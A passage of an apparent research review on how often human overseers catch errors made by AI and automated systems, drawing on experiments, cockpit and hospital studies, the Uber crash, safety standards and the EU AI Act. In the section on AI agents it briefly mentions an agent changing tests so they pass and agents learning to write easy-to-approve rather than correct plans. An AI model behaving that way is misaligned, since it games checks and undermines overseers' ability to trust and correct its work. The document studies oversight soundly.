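The studies so far cannot separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of knowing that AI produced it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a grade of 5 out of 10 that was randomly labelled as coming from a colleague or from an AI grader. The grade was always either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. The teachers also had a list showing which of the five answers were correct.

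A teacher who left the suggested grade unchanged would be three points from the fair grade. Teachers who saw a harsh grade labelled as a colleague's ended up 1.39 points away on average, and those who saw the same grade labelled as an AI's ended up 1.59 points away. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. The label made no significant difference for lenient grades.

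The AI label therefore weakened oversight in one direction only. Teachers corrected too little in either case, which matters more than the label's effect. Even with a list that practically gave them the answer, they removed only about half of the error in a harsh grade (54 percent if it came from a colleague, 47 percent if it came from an AI) and less than half in a lenient one. Some may have disagreed that four correct answers out of five deserve exactly 8. Others may have rushed, since finishing the survey earned only a half-euro donation to charity.

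It is less clear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief in the AI's competence. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades, and they gave those ratings after deciding on a grade. Because no teacher saw a correct grade, the experiment cannot show whether the label changed their sensitivity or only their threshold.

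Facial recognition software often proposes a match, which a person must confirm before anyone acts on it. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study that tested how well nearly 4,000 people recognised faces and compared their judgements with those of six algorithms. The people who scored highest agreed most with the algorithms. David Dobolyi, who led the study, concludes that organisations should measure how good a reviewer is, as they would with a model.

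That is sensible advice, but how often reviewers agree with an algorithm does not measure how well they catch its errors. Suppose an algorithm is right about 95 percent of pairs of faces, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's. A reviewer who is right 70 percent of the time will agree with it on 68 percent of pairs, and one who is right 90 percent of the time will agree on 86 percent. Better reviewers agree more simply because they are right more often. The study does not show how many of the algorithm's false matches they would catch, and the number could be low if good reviewers and the algorithm find the same pairs confusing.

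### Faults in AI-written code

Programmers now spend much of their time reviewing code that a model wrote, but few controlled experiments measure how many of the faults in it they find. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) comes close by having programmers repair faulty programs, some with a language model's help and some without. Those without it solved more tasks correctly and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Each wrong submission from the group with help means that the programmer didn't notice that the repair failed, whether the model or the programmer had suggested it. The model did help on one of the harder tasks, but nobody who used it finished the hardest. The models of 2025 were also much worse at programming than today's.

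The label seems to have affected developers differently than it affected the teachers. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), developers reviewed four Python files while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers had marked some passages as the work of a language model, though people had written all of the code. Developers spent longer on the marked passages but did not examine them more thoroughly. Extra time is therefore weak evidence of extra care, and a company that logs review times could easily mistake one for the other.

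### Which remedies help people detect errors

A remedy can improve people's ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, or it can change only how readily they reject outputs. The second effect can still be worthwhile if people were too trusting or too suspicious to begin with.

Explanations are the most studied remedy, but they have generally worked poorly. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In Berger and colleagues' data, expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with unexplained advice. Explanations of wrong answers are often as fluent as explanations of right ones, so they raise acceptance of both.

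Explanations that make an answer quick to check are the exception. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task. A worked route through a maze might qualify, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall, but a paragraph of medical reasoning usually does not. Shi and colleagues cite a related result that fact-checkers relied on AI more appropriately when it gave them search results and evidence but not its own verdict. These are among the few results that suggest people got better at detecting errors, and did not just change how readily they accepted the AI's answers.

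Making people decide before they see the AI's answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing, has had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog*, it reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. It did not help in the heart-sound study. Neely reports that physicians who formed their own view first were right 52 percent of the time in the final stage, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first, although with so few physicians some of that gap may be chance. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, doctors did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

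Berger and colleagues' results suggest why deciding before seeing the AI's answer may not be enough. People who have committed to an answer tend to keep it, almost as often when the AI is right as when it is wrong. They therefore accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones, mostly because their threshold for accepting the AI's answers is higher. A first answer given alone is still useful because it records what the person thought before the AI could influence them. An organisation can use those records to measure how far its reviewers' errors overlap with the AI's.

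A general warning that the AI can make mistakes appears beside right and wrong answers alike. It does not show people which statements to doubt, so it can improve detection only if it makes them check more carefully. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial that found, according to its title, that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail. The same review describes 77 people who worked with a model that had plausible falsehoods planted in its answers. Those who relied on it too much pasted in whole paragraphs and did not read the task properly, and some accepted false information even after hesitating over it.

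Warnings about particular cases work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with training in AI. Each assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models judged the recommendation to be. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning of those who saw this information 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

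A traffic light that turns red more often for wrong answers could raise people's sensitivity by giving them new information. The trial can't confirm that it did, because the published result is an average score over right and wrong recommendations, and physicians who began too trusting would also have scored higher if they had become more suspicious in general. The trial also can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light depends on the other models detecting the error, and the high correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's mistakes suggests that they will sometimes miss it too. A green light on a wrong answer might then affect physicians as a plausible citation affected the dermatologists.

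AI assistants that do part of the reviewing have the least encouraging results. Shi and colleagues tried two, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study of another, in which expert developers received code reviews written by a language model. The developers found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. The reviews drew their attention to whatever the model had noticed, so they looked in different places rather than shifting their threshold. Similarly, the mammogram readers found fewer cancers on images that their software had left unmarked.

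### Comparison with the handbook's 0.9

The table shows how often people caught the AI's errors. The studies count a catch in different ways, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Share of AI answers that were wrong | What counts as a catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, unaided | 35% | Most common of three raters' answers is right | 37% |
| Same, with candidate answers | 35% | Same | 21% |
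| Berger and colleagues | 23% | Person with advice is right | about 45% |
| Chanda and colleagues | about 12% | Physician keeps a right answer against wrong advice | 65% |
| Heart sounds, last stage (Neely) | 100% | Physician is right | 58% |
| Mammograms (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 30% | Radiologist is right | 20–46% |
| Goulas and colleagues, harsh AI grade | 100% | Share of the grading error removed | 47% |

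None of these figures is near the handbook's 0.9, but that value applies only to plainly visible errors. A doctor who does not know the correct diagnosis cannot see that the AI's is wrong. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided raters got over a third of all items wrong, so they should not be expected to catch nine-tenths of a model's errors on the same items.

Two results reached about 0.9 where errors were easier to recognise. Unaided raters recognised 89.7 percent of the detailed unsafe plans, and physicians who saw no support in the model's citations kept their right answer 92 percent of the time. Both groups had independent grounds for their judgement, but so did the teachers, who had a list of correct answers and still fell far short of 0.9.

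The handbook's rule for dependence fits the experiments better than its basic value does. Under high dependence, a checker who would otherwise catch 90 percent of errors catches 45 percent. This is in the middle of the table's range and matches the rough figure from Berger and colleagues' ten datasets. The match is partly luck, because the tasks differ so much, but it suggests high dependence as a starting value for a person who reads an AI's answer before judging it.

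### Why experiments contain so many errors

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, half the recommendations physicians saw were wrong. Deployed systems are usually wrong less often. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial of a language model in which experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs and judged 42 unsafe or somewhat unsafe. All 1,000 came from cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, so the rate for ordinary outputs may be different.

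Researchers use high fault rates because they need errors to study. If 72 physicians judge six cases each, they make 432 judgements. A trial of that size would probably contain no wrong recommendations if the fault rate were one in 1,000, compared with 216 at a rate of one half. Shi and colleagues also wanted high fault rates because people can add little to a model that is nearly always right, so they excluded tasks on which their screening models scored 70 percent or more.

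This probably makes detection rates too high for any given kind of error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold, β, that also includes the value or cost of each outcome:

β = [(share of outputs that are correct) / (share that are wrong)] × [(value of a correct approval + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)].

If catching an error matters as much as sparing a correct output, β is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and about 23 when 4.2 percent are. A reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 who follows the rule would catch 84 percent of errors at the higher error rate and 29 percent at the lower one. If catching an error mattered ten times as much as sparing a correct output, the 29 percent would rise to 72 percent. People don't follow the rule exactly, but in the experiments on rare targets they did become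 more reluctant to report a target as targets became rarer.

By the same calculation, experiments also overstate the rate of false overrides. The reviewer who catches 84 percent of errors also rejects 16 percent of correct outputs, while the one who catches 29 percent rejects only about 0.5 percent. An organisation that took both rates from an experiment would therefore expect reviewers to catch more errors and reject more correct outputs than they actually would. For the same reason, the break-even fault rate of 28 percent from Berger and colleagues' data is probably too high if the AI used in the workplace makes errors much less often than theirs did.

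Frequent errors also give people a chance to learn that the system is unreliable, but they may still not learn it. In the heart-sound study, most of the physicians never reported the decline, even when the AI was wrong every time. If a system made only one error in several hundred outputs, people would have even less to learn from.

Other features of the experiments may make people miss more errors than they would at work. Researchers often choose plausible errors, while some real ones are absurd and easy to spot. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust before the errors began. Online raters and survey volunteers lose nothing when they miss an error, and reviewers at work may know their material much better. For obvious faults in familiar work, real detection rates could therefore be higher than those in the table. There is less reason to expect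 this for subtle faults, which are likely to make up a growing share of the remaining faults as the systems improve.

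## Checking and supervision observed at work

At work, people often go through a check without really checking, and they usually catch far fewer errors than the nine in ten given in the handbook. Airline crews on 60 ordinary flights corrected 18 percent of their departures from procedure. Nurses in a children's hospital did almost all the double-checks that policy required, but the second nurse worked independently in only 1 percent of cases. People caught a much larger share of errors that soon became obvious, and pilots caught about three-quarters of some kinds.

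Most of these counts come from people checking each other's work. There is less evidence about people who supervise machines in real jobs, and it comes mainly from accident investigations, users' own accounts and surveys.

### Pilots watching each other and the autopilot

Airline pilots rely on checklists and on monitoring, in which one pilot flies while the other keeps track of the aircraft, its systems and the first pilot's actions. In the NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) report how well both worked on flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew and noted every departure from written procedure, however small.

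There were 899 of these deviations, or 15 per flight. One airline's checklists had 197 items in total, so the average of 3.2 checklist deviations per flight is about 1.6 percent of items. Because each item can go wrong in several ways, Dismukes and Berman put the rate per opportunity well below 1 percent. This estimate agrees with error rates recorded for other skilled work.

The crews, or sometimes an air traffic controller, caught and corrected 161 of the 899. The share varied enormously with the type of deviation.

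| Deviation | Observed | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong setting on the autopilot's control panel | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Failure to start a checklist | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| Poor coordination with air traffic control | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Aircraft systems set up wrongly | 62 | 32 | 52% |
| Required callout late or missing | 211 | 12 | 6% |
| Going straight to the checklist without first setting the controls | 48 | 1 | 2% |
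| Required verification left out | 113 | 1 | 1% |
| All deviations, including other types | 899 | 161 | 18% |

The overall figure makes crews look worse than they were, because many deviations were hardly worth correcting. On 31 of the flights, Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of each deviation. About 89 percent had no visible effect, and 9 percent put the aircraft in a state the crew should have avoided, such as flying at the wrong speed. Two earlier studies found higher correction rates, 36 percent on real flights and 63 percent in a simulator, probably in part because they excluded trivial deviations.

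Some pilots may also have noticed a deviation and said nothing, which Berman could not distinguish from failing to notice it. Captains who were monitoring corrected 28 percent of the first officer's deviations, while first officers corrected only 12 percent of the captain's. A first officer has less authority than the captain, and may make the cockpit tense by repeatedly pointing out small lapses.

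Pilots can detect a problem during landing and still fail to act on it. On nine flights, the aircraft was not stable by the point where the airline's rules required it to be, meaning that its speed, path and engine power were not yet all right. One crew broke off the landing as required. The other eight continued and stabilised the aircraft before touchdown, though one did so only 200 feet above the ground and landed long. These pilots had the relevant readings in front of them. A pilot who sees a fault has to challenge a colleague or abandon a landing, whereas laboratory volunteers only have to press a button.

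The most common deviation involved a check on automation. When an aircraft comes within 1,000 feet of its assigned altitude, a pilot is supposed to say so, which prompts both pilots to watch whether the autopilot levels off. A chime sounds at about the same moment. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this callout, or made it only after the chime, about a third of the time. The autopilot still levelled off correctly. But if someone has set it up wrongly, the chime may not sound either, so pilots who wait for the chime depend on the automation to remind them to check it.

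Before a Helios Airways flight from Cyprus in August 2005, someone, apparently a maintenance worker, left the cabin pressure control on manual. The pilots missed it when they prepared the cockpit, on the checklist before starting the engines, and again on the checklist after takeoff. They then mistook the cabin altitude warning for a different alarm and lost consciousness, and all 121 people on board died. The three checks were far from independent, because the same two pilots made all of them and presumably expected the control to be where it almost always was.

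Crews also differed, with between one and 38 deviations per flight. Those with more deviations before takeoff tended to have more afterwards (correlation 0.54), so the differences were not all due to chance. The eight crews flying together for the first time averaged 22.4 deviations, compared with 14.2 for the rest. An airline that applied the average detection rate to every crew would greatly overestimate how well some of them detect errors.

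### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose without help. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what the answer should be, as the assembler told the inspector in the torque-wrench case.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020), observers followed 298 nurses in an Australian children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

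Policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of these (92.5 percent), an independent check on 36 (1.0 percent), and an incomplete check or none on 231 (6.5 percent). An audit of second signatures alone would have shown high compliance, even though few of the checks were independent.

Errors were about as common with these required checks as without them. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. That range is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the handbook's figure, because a check that caught nine errors in ten would cut the odds by about 90 percent. Nurses may have skipped the check mostly for easy doses, which would hide some of the benefit, and no check can prevent a mistake made after it. But these explanations would have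 to be very strong to hide an effect that large. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether independent checks work.

Voluntary checks look more effective. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those 416 (confidence interval 5 to 46 percent). A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something specific to look for. Alternatively, careful nurses may both ask for more checks and make fewer mistakes, in which case the check itself might contribute little. Westbrook and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations because the nurses chose when to check.

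Each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes of nursing time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and any benefit was too small to detect.

Other hospital studies disagree about whether double-checks reduce errors. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review, found 13 studies, ten of them observational. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, only three of the 13 were of good quality. One of these found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only whether nurses did the checks. Nurses did between about half and almost all of the required checks. Zhao and colleagues note that many studies count a second signature as a check, whether or not the second nurse worked independently, so some of the disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of check.

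Nurses skip or shorten checks because they are interrupted, they can't find a free colleague, or the room is crowded. Some also think the check is pointless. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, calls primed checking "performative at best". One nurse said of a dose that had not changed for three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning is probably correct on most days, but it fails when something has changed. The same reasoning would lead an overseer to stop reading the output of a machine that has been right all week.

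Staff can also do a task properly and then barely check it. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, had 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital prepare and give morphine to a mannequin. A proper double-check had seven parts. Staff had to verify the patient, drug, dose, route and time independently, look at the original prescription and the drug itself, and speak aloud. The median pair did one of the seven. In the double-check, 48 percent of pairs rechecked the dose and 24 percent rechecked the patient's identity. Only 12 percent rechecked the timing, though nearly every pair had looked up the time of the last dose while preparing the new one.

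Hannou and colleagues had planted four errors, and the share of pairs that caught each one was similar.

| Planted error | Pairs that caught it |
|---|---|
| Drug past its expiry date | 63% |
| Wristband that did not match the patient's record | 60% |
| Wrong strength or form of morphine | 55% |
| Opioid allergy in the patient's record | 55% |

These rates cover the whole task, so a pair could catch an error without doing any double-check. Staff were probably more alert than usual, because this was a training exercise on drug safety with two assessors in the room. But some errors were subtle, such as small differences in the patient's name and date of birth.

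Careful checking is even harder in emergencies. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 drug errors were still correctable when the nurses reached the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses discussed the incorrect step but did not recognise the mistake. Even if the 29 errors were independent, this result would be consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 10 percent, but not with the handbook's 90 percent.

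### A test driver and a car that usually worked

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An automated system was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence of events from the car's data and a camera inside it.

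The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. It registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but held off braking for a second. Uber's engineers had programmed this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over.

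The operator was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road.

NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react. Someone supervising an automated car might have less time, because they may first wait to see whether the car will brake instead of braking as soon as they see a pedestrian.

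The operator had good reason to expect an uneventful trip. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times. Her record at Uber was clean, and the company had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

By the night of the crash, Uber had removed most of the other safeguards, and the car's safety depended almost entirely on one person paying attention. In autumn 2017 Uber stopped sending a second person in each car. It also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Supervisors could have watched the videos from inside the cars but rarely did.

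A single case like this can show that a failure is possible and how it happens. A trained operator can stop watching for long periods without anyone finding out, because the car can drive well whether or not the operator is paying attention. The crash also shows that the design relied on a person when only about a second was left.

We cannot work out from this case how often operators miss a fault. We would need to know how many times the car needed an operator to intervene and how many times the operator did. The 50,000 earlier trips don't help, since the car may not have needed intervention on most of them.

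One crash also can't show how much of the distraction came from the automation. The NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but some people watch videos while driving ordinary cars. Uber's records are better evidence that the problem went beyond one careless employee. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber occasionally reviewed cabin videos and identified 18 other operators who had broken its phone rules. After the crash, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

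### Approving what an AI agent does

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and often stops to ask the user's permission. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that, in the short term, users face so many requests that they stop reading them, which developers call approval fatigue. Users also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do exactly what its plan describes, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. For the long term, the researchers apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to the use of AI agents. They add that if developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write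 plans that are easy to approve rather than correct.

The short-term part of the claim fits what researchers saw in hospitals and cockpits, where people also cut back on repetitive checks that rarely found anything. The long-term part has less direct support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay with help is a different task from supervising an agent. A proper test would have to measure how many faults the same overseers catch at the start and again after months of the work.

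How often users approve an agent's requests is a poor measure of how well they check them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. A careful user who rejects eight of the harmful ones and ten of the harmless ones approves 98.2 percent. A user who approves everything without reading it approves 100 percent. Both rates look alarmingly high, and they differ by less than two percentage points, even though only the careful user stops any harmful requests.

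Mitchell and colleagues suggest more informative measures, such as whether users spend longer on complicated requests than on simple ones, and how often they catch errors that the company has planted. Only the planted errors give a detection rate directly. Review times are harder to interpret, as the eye-tracking study of developers showed, and practice can also make people faster without making them careless. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to improve the measure instead of the work.

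*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), on developers who use software agents, notes that users need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced, because it can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. For example, a programmer might see that every test passes and miss that the agent changed the tests to make them pass.

### What people say about their checking

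Most people who use AI say they check its output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About 75 percent of those who answered a question about checking said they checked at least some of the time, for instance by comparing the output with other online sources. Seventy percent of all respondents said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11 percent found its results very trustworthy.

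The 75 percent is a share of people, not outputs, and someone who checks one answer in 50 could truthfully say that they check some of the time. The survey also can't show whether the checks found anything. The answers describe the AI systems and habits of spring 2025, so they may be a poor guide to what people do now. Kelley and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on how people check AI output in everyday use. They mention a survey by Lee and colleagues in which office workers said that they checked AI output against its sources, but that lack of time limited how critically they could think.

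Self-reports can mislead even when people are honest. If asked, nearly all the nurses observed by Westbrook and colleagues could have said they double-checked the medicines that required it, but only an observer at the bedside could see that one nurse was telling the other the answer.

Records sometimes contradict what people say. The Uber operator told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction then, and the streaming company's records showed a programme playing throughout. A company that wants to know how its staff supervise an AI system should therefore treat their answers as evidence of what they believe they do, or think they should do, and measure the checking separately.

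### Where people do catch errors

The pilots were best at catching errors that soon had a visible effect or that someone else could notice. A wrong autopilot setting shows on a display and then in the aircraft's path. If a crew misunderstands an instruction, the controller can see that the aircraft is not doing what it should. But skipping a verification has no visible effect, and crews caught one in 113 of these omissions.

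Independent information also helped in individual cases. On one flight, a first officer heard a ground controller direct another aircraft onto a collision course with theirs and objected at once. On another, the captain forgot to engage the automatic throttle for takeoff, and the first officer switched it on as the aircraft passed 80 knots. Both first officers had a clear idea of what should be happening that did not come from the person who had made the mistake.

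In the morphine exercise, physicians and other staff tended to catch different errors, presumably because each group found more of what it was used to looking for. Physicians caught the patient's allergy in 75 percent of pairs, compared with 47 percent for nurses and healthcare assistants. The nurses and assistants caught the expired drug in 69 percent of pairs, compared with 46 percent for physicians.

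Overseers also need time to respond, and an alert can help them use it, as the Uber operator's trip shows. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automated system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. The car did not alert her to the later failure, and she missed it. The pedestrian was in plain view for several seconds, but an overseer who is looking elsewhere can miss even a visible fault.

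Some pilots had habits that forced them to look. One pointed at each switch while calling it out. Another waited for the captain to check each change to the flight computer before confirming it. A third always looked at a particular light switch at 500 feet to confirm that the aircraft had clearance to land. Dismukes and Berman recommend such techniques but did not measure how many more errors these pilots caught. But the habits turn a passive check into an action, and the handbook credits that change with the largest improvement.

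Hardly any of these successes involve an error by the machine itself. A wrong autopilot setting is a pilot's mistake, and a disengagement alert means the system has detected its own problem. The successes are therefore weak evidence of how well people catch an automated system's errors when it gives no warning.

### Errors that nobody counts

An organisation's records usually contain only the errors that someone noticed. If a bank's reviewers log 40 faults in a month, there may have been 44 faults or 400. If they log 20 the next month, the log won't show whether the software improved or the reviewers were checking less carefully.

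Uber kept a record when a reviewer of its cabin videos found a violation but not when a reviewer found nothing, so it could not say how many videos its staff had watched. Without that number, nobody can calculate a rate from the 18 violations. At the Swiss hospital, opioids accounted for 21 percent of the errors staff reported in giving medicines in 2022, but staff can report only the errors they know about.

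Accident statistics are biased the other way. An earlier NTSB study found poor monitoring or a failure to challenge a colleague in 84 percent of major airline accidents that it attributed to crew error. The sample excludes flights on which a pilot caught the mistake in time, so the figure shows that failed monitoring is common in these accidents but not how often monitoring fails.

The cockpit and hospital studies avoided both problems by having someone watch the work and judge it against a separate standard. But observers miss things too. Berman was busiest taking notes when the crews were busiest, and he recorded more deviations in the aircraft types he knew best. People may also take more care when someone is watching, so the true rates of uncaught errors could be higher than these studies suggest.

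Where nobody can observe the work, two reviewers can check the same outputs separately and compare their findings to estimate roughly how many faults they both missed. Suppose the first finds 40 faults and the second finds 30, with 24 in common. The second reviewer caught 24 of the first's 40, or 60 percent. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all faults, the total is 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Together the reviewers found 46, so they probably missed about four.

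This calculation assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent, which the inspection and mammography studies give good reason to doubt. If the software had also produced 50 faults too subtle for either reviewer to see, both logs would be unchanged and the estimate would still be four.

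## What safety standards and AI law assume about human overseers

Engineers who design chemical plants may assume that an operator will respond correctly to an alarm about nine times in ten, provided the operator has clear instructions, enough time and an alarm that still works when other equipment has failed. The European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems but does not state what share of errors they should catch. An inspector can therefore ask a chemical company for evidence that its operators are as reliable as it claims, but has no such figure to check for people overseeing an AI system.

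### Counting an operator as a safeguard

Chemical companies often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a process needs more safeguards. An analyst estimates how often something could start an accident, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries.

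In the example, a reactor that makes plastics loses its cooling water. Pressure rises, and if nothing stops it, a column attached to the reactor could burst and release flammable vapour.

| Event or failed safeguard | Value | Resulting frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | 0.1 per year | Once in 10 years |
| Something nearby could ignite the vapour | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Automatic control fails to shut off the steam | 0.1 | Once in 1,000 years |
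| Operator fails to respond to the alarm | 0.1 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Someone is in the area | 0.1 | Once in 100,000 years |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | Once in 10 million years |

When the alarm signals low cooling water flow, the operator has to shut off the steam that heats the reactor. The analysts chose 0.1 because someone is always in the control room. They counted the alarm as a separate safeguard because it runs on a different controller from the automatic temperature control. If both used the same controller, one fault could disable both.

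Without the operator, the estimate would be once in a million years. An operator who missed half of the alarms would improve it only to once in two million years. The draft lists typical failure probabilities of 0.5 to 1.0 for a person under stress, and a warning that a reactor is about to overheat is presumably stressful. The value of 0.1 is therefore justified only if training and preparation have made the response almost routine.

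A company needs much stronger evidence to claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives 0.1 as the typical failure probability for an operator's action and 0.01 as the best achievable, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009), written after a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at Buncefield in England in 2005, limits an ordinary alarm to a tenfold reduction. To claim more, the company has to assess the alarm and the operator together as a formal safety system. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (2020) sets the same limit. In Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a former HSE inspector recalls working on the stricter principle that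 protection against major hazards must not depend on a person responding to an alarm.

The tenfold limit is partly a convention because it marks the point where stricter rules begin, so a company that claims exactly 0.1 may not have based that figure on measurements.

### What the operator needs

*Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, by the consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), sets out when a company may count on a human response. The company may not count on the operator who caused a problem to correct it, because the tiredness or misunderstanding behind the mistake may still be there. The operator must also have a written guide to the response and practise it. The company may not count on a response that requires the operator to diagnose a new kind of fault.

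The operator must also have enough time. The Leadership Group describes a 20-metre fuel tank that fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level rises 20 centimetres every five minutes. It allows the operator five minutes to stop the flow before an automatic cut-off takes over, so it puts the alarm 20 centimetres below the cut-off level. Bridges and colleagues would allow five minutes just for deciding what to do, even with an unmistakable alarm and a simple process, so by their figures the alarm should sound earlier.

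They also report 98 drills at three companies in which every operator responded correctly and in time. Average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, and the time limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. By the rule used for clean audits, 98 successes suggest an overall failure rate below about 3 percent. But each alarm was drilled at most 12 times, and some only five times. Operators who failed one time in ten would still pass all five drills 59 percent of the time. The drills also didn't test whether operators would notice an alarm, because each drill began when a supervisor handed the operator a card describing it.

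Conditions in an ordinary plant may be too poor for a company to claim any credit for its operators' responses. Under the consultants' formula, an operator who practises a response once a year fails about 2 percent of the time if everything else is in order. The consultants double that rate for slight fatigue and multiply it by 20 for missing or inaccurate procedures, both of which they describe as normal in the industry. Together, these conditions raise the failure rate to about 88 percent. A company has to fix its procedures before it can claim that its operators succeed nine times in ten.

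Few people who review AI output would qualify under these rules. For example, a bank employee who approves loan decisions drafted by software gets no alarm when a decision is wrong, reads the software's reasoning before forming an opinion, and may next face an error unlike any before it. The employee might still catch many errors, but a safety analyst would not let the bank rely on the employee to do so.

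### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act sets the rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. These rules do not apply yet. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The delay was partly meant to let companies see the technical standards before they have to comply.

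The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows no amendments to the article itself. Its five paragraphs contain the following requirements.

| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use |
| 2 | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including under foreseeable misuse |
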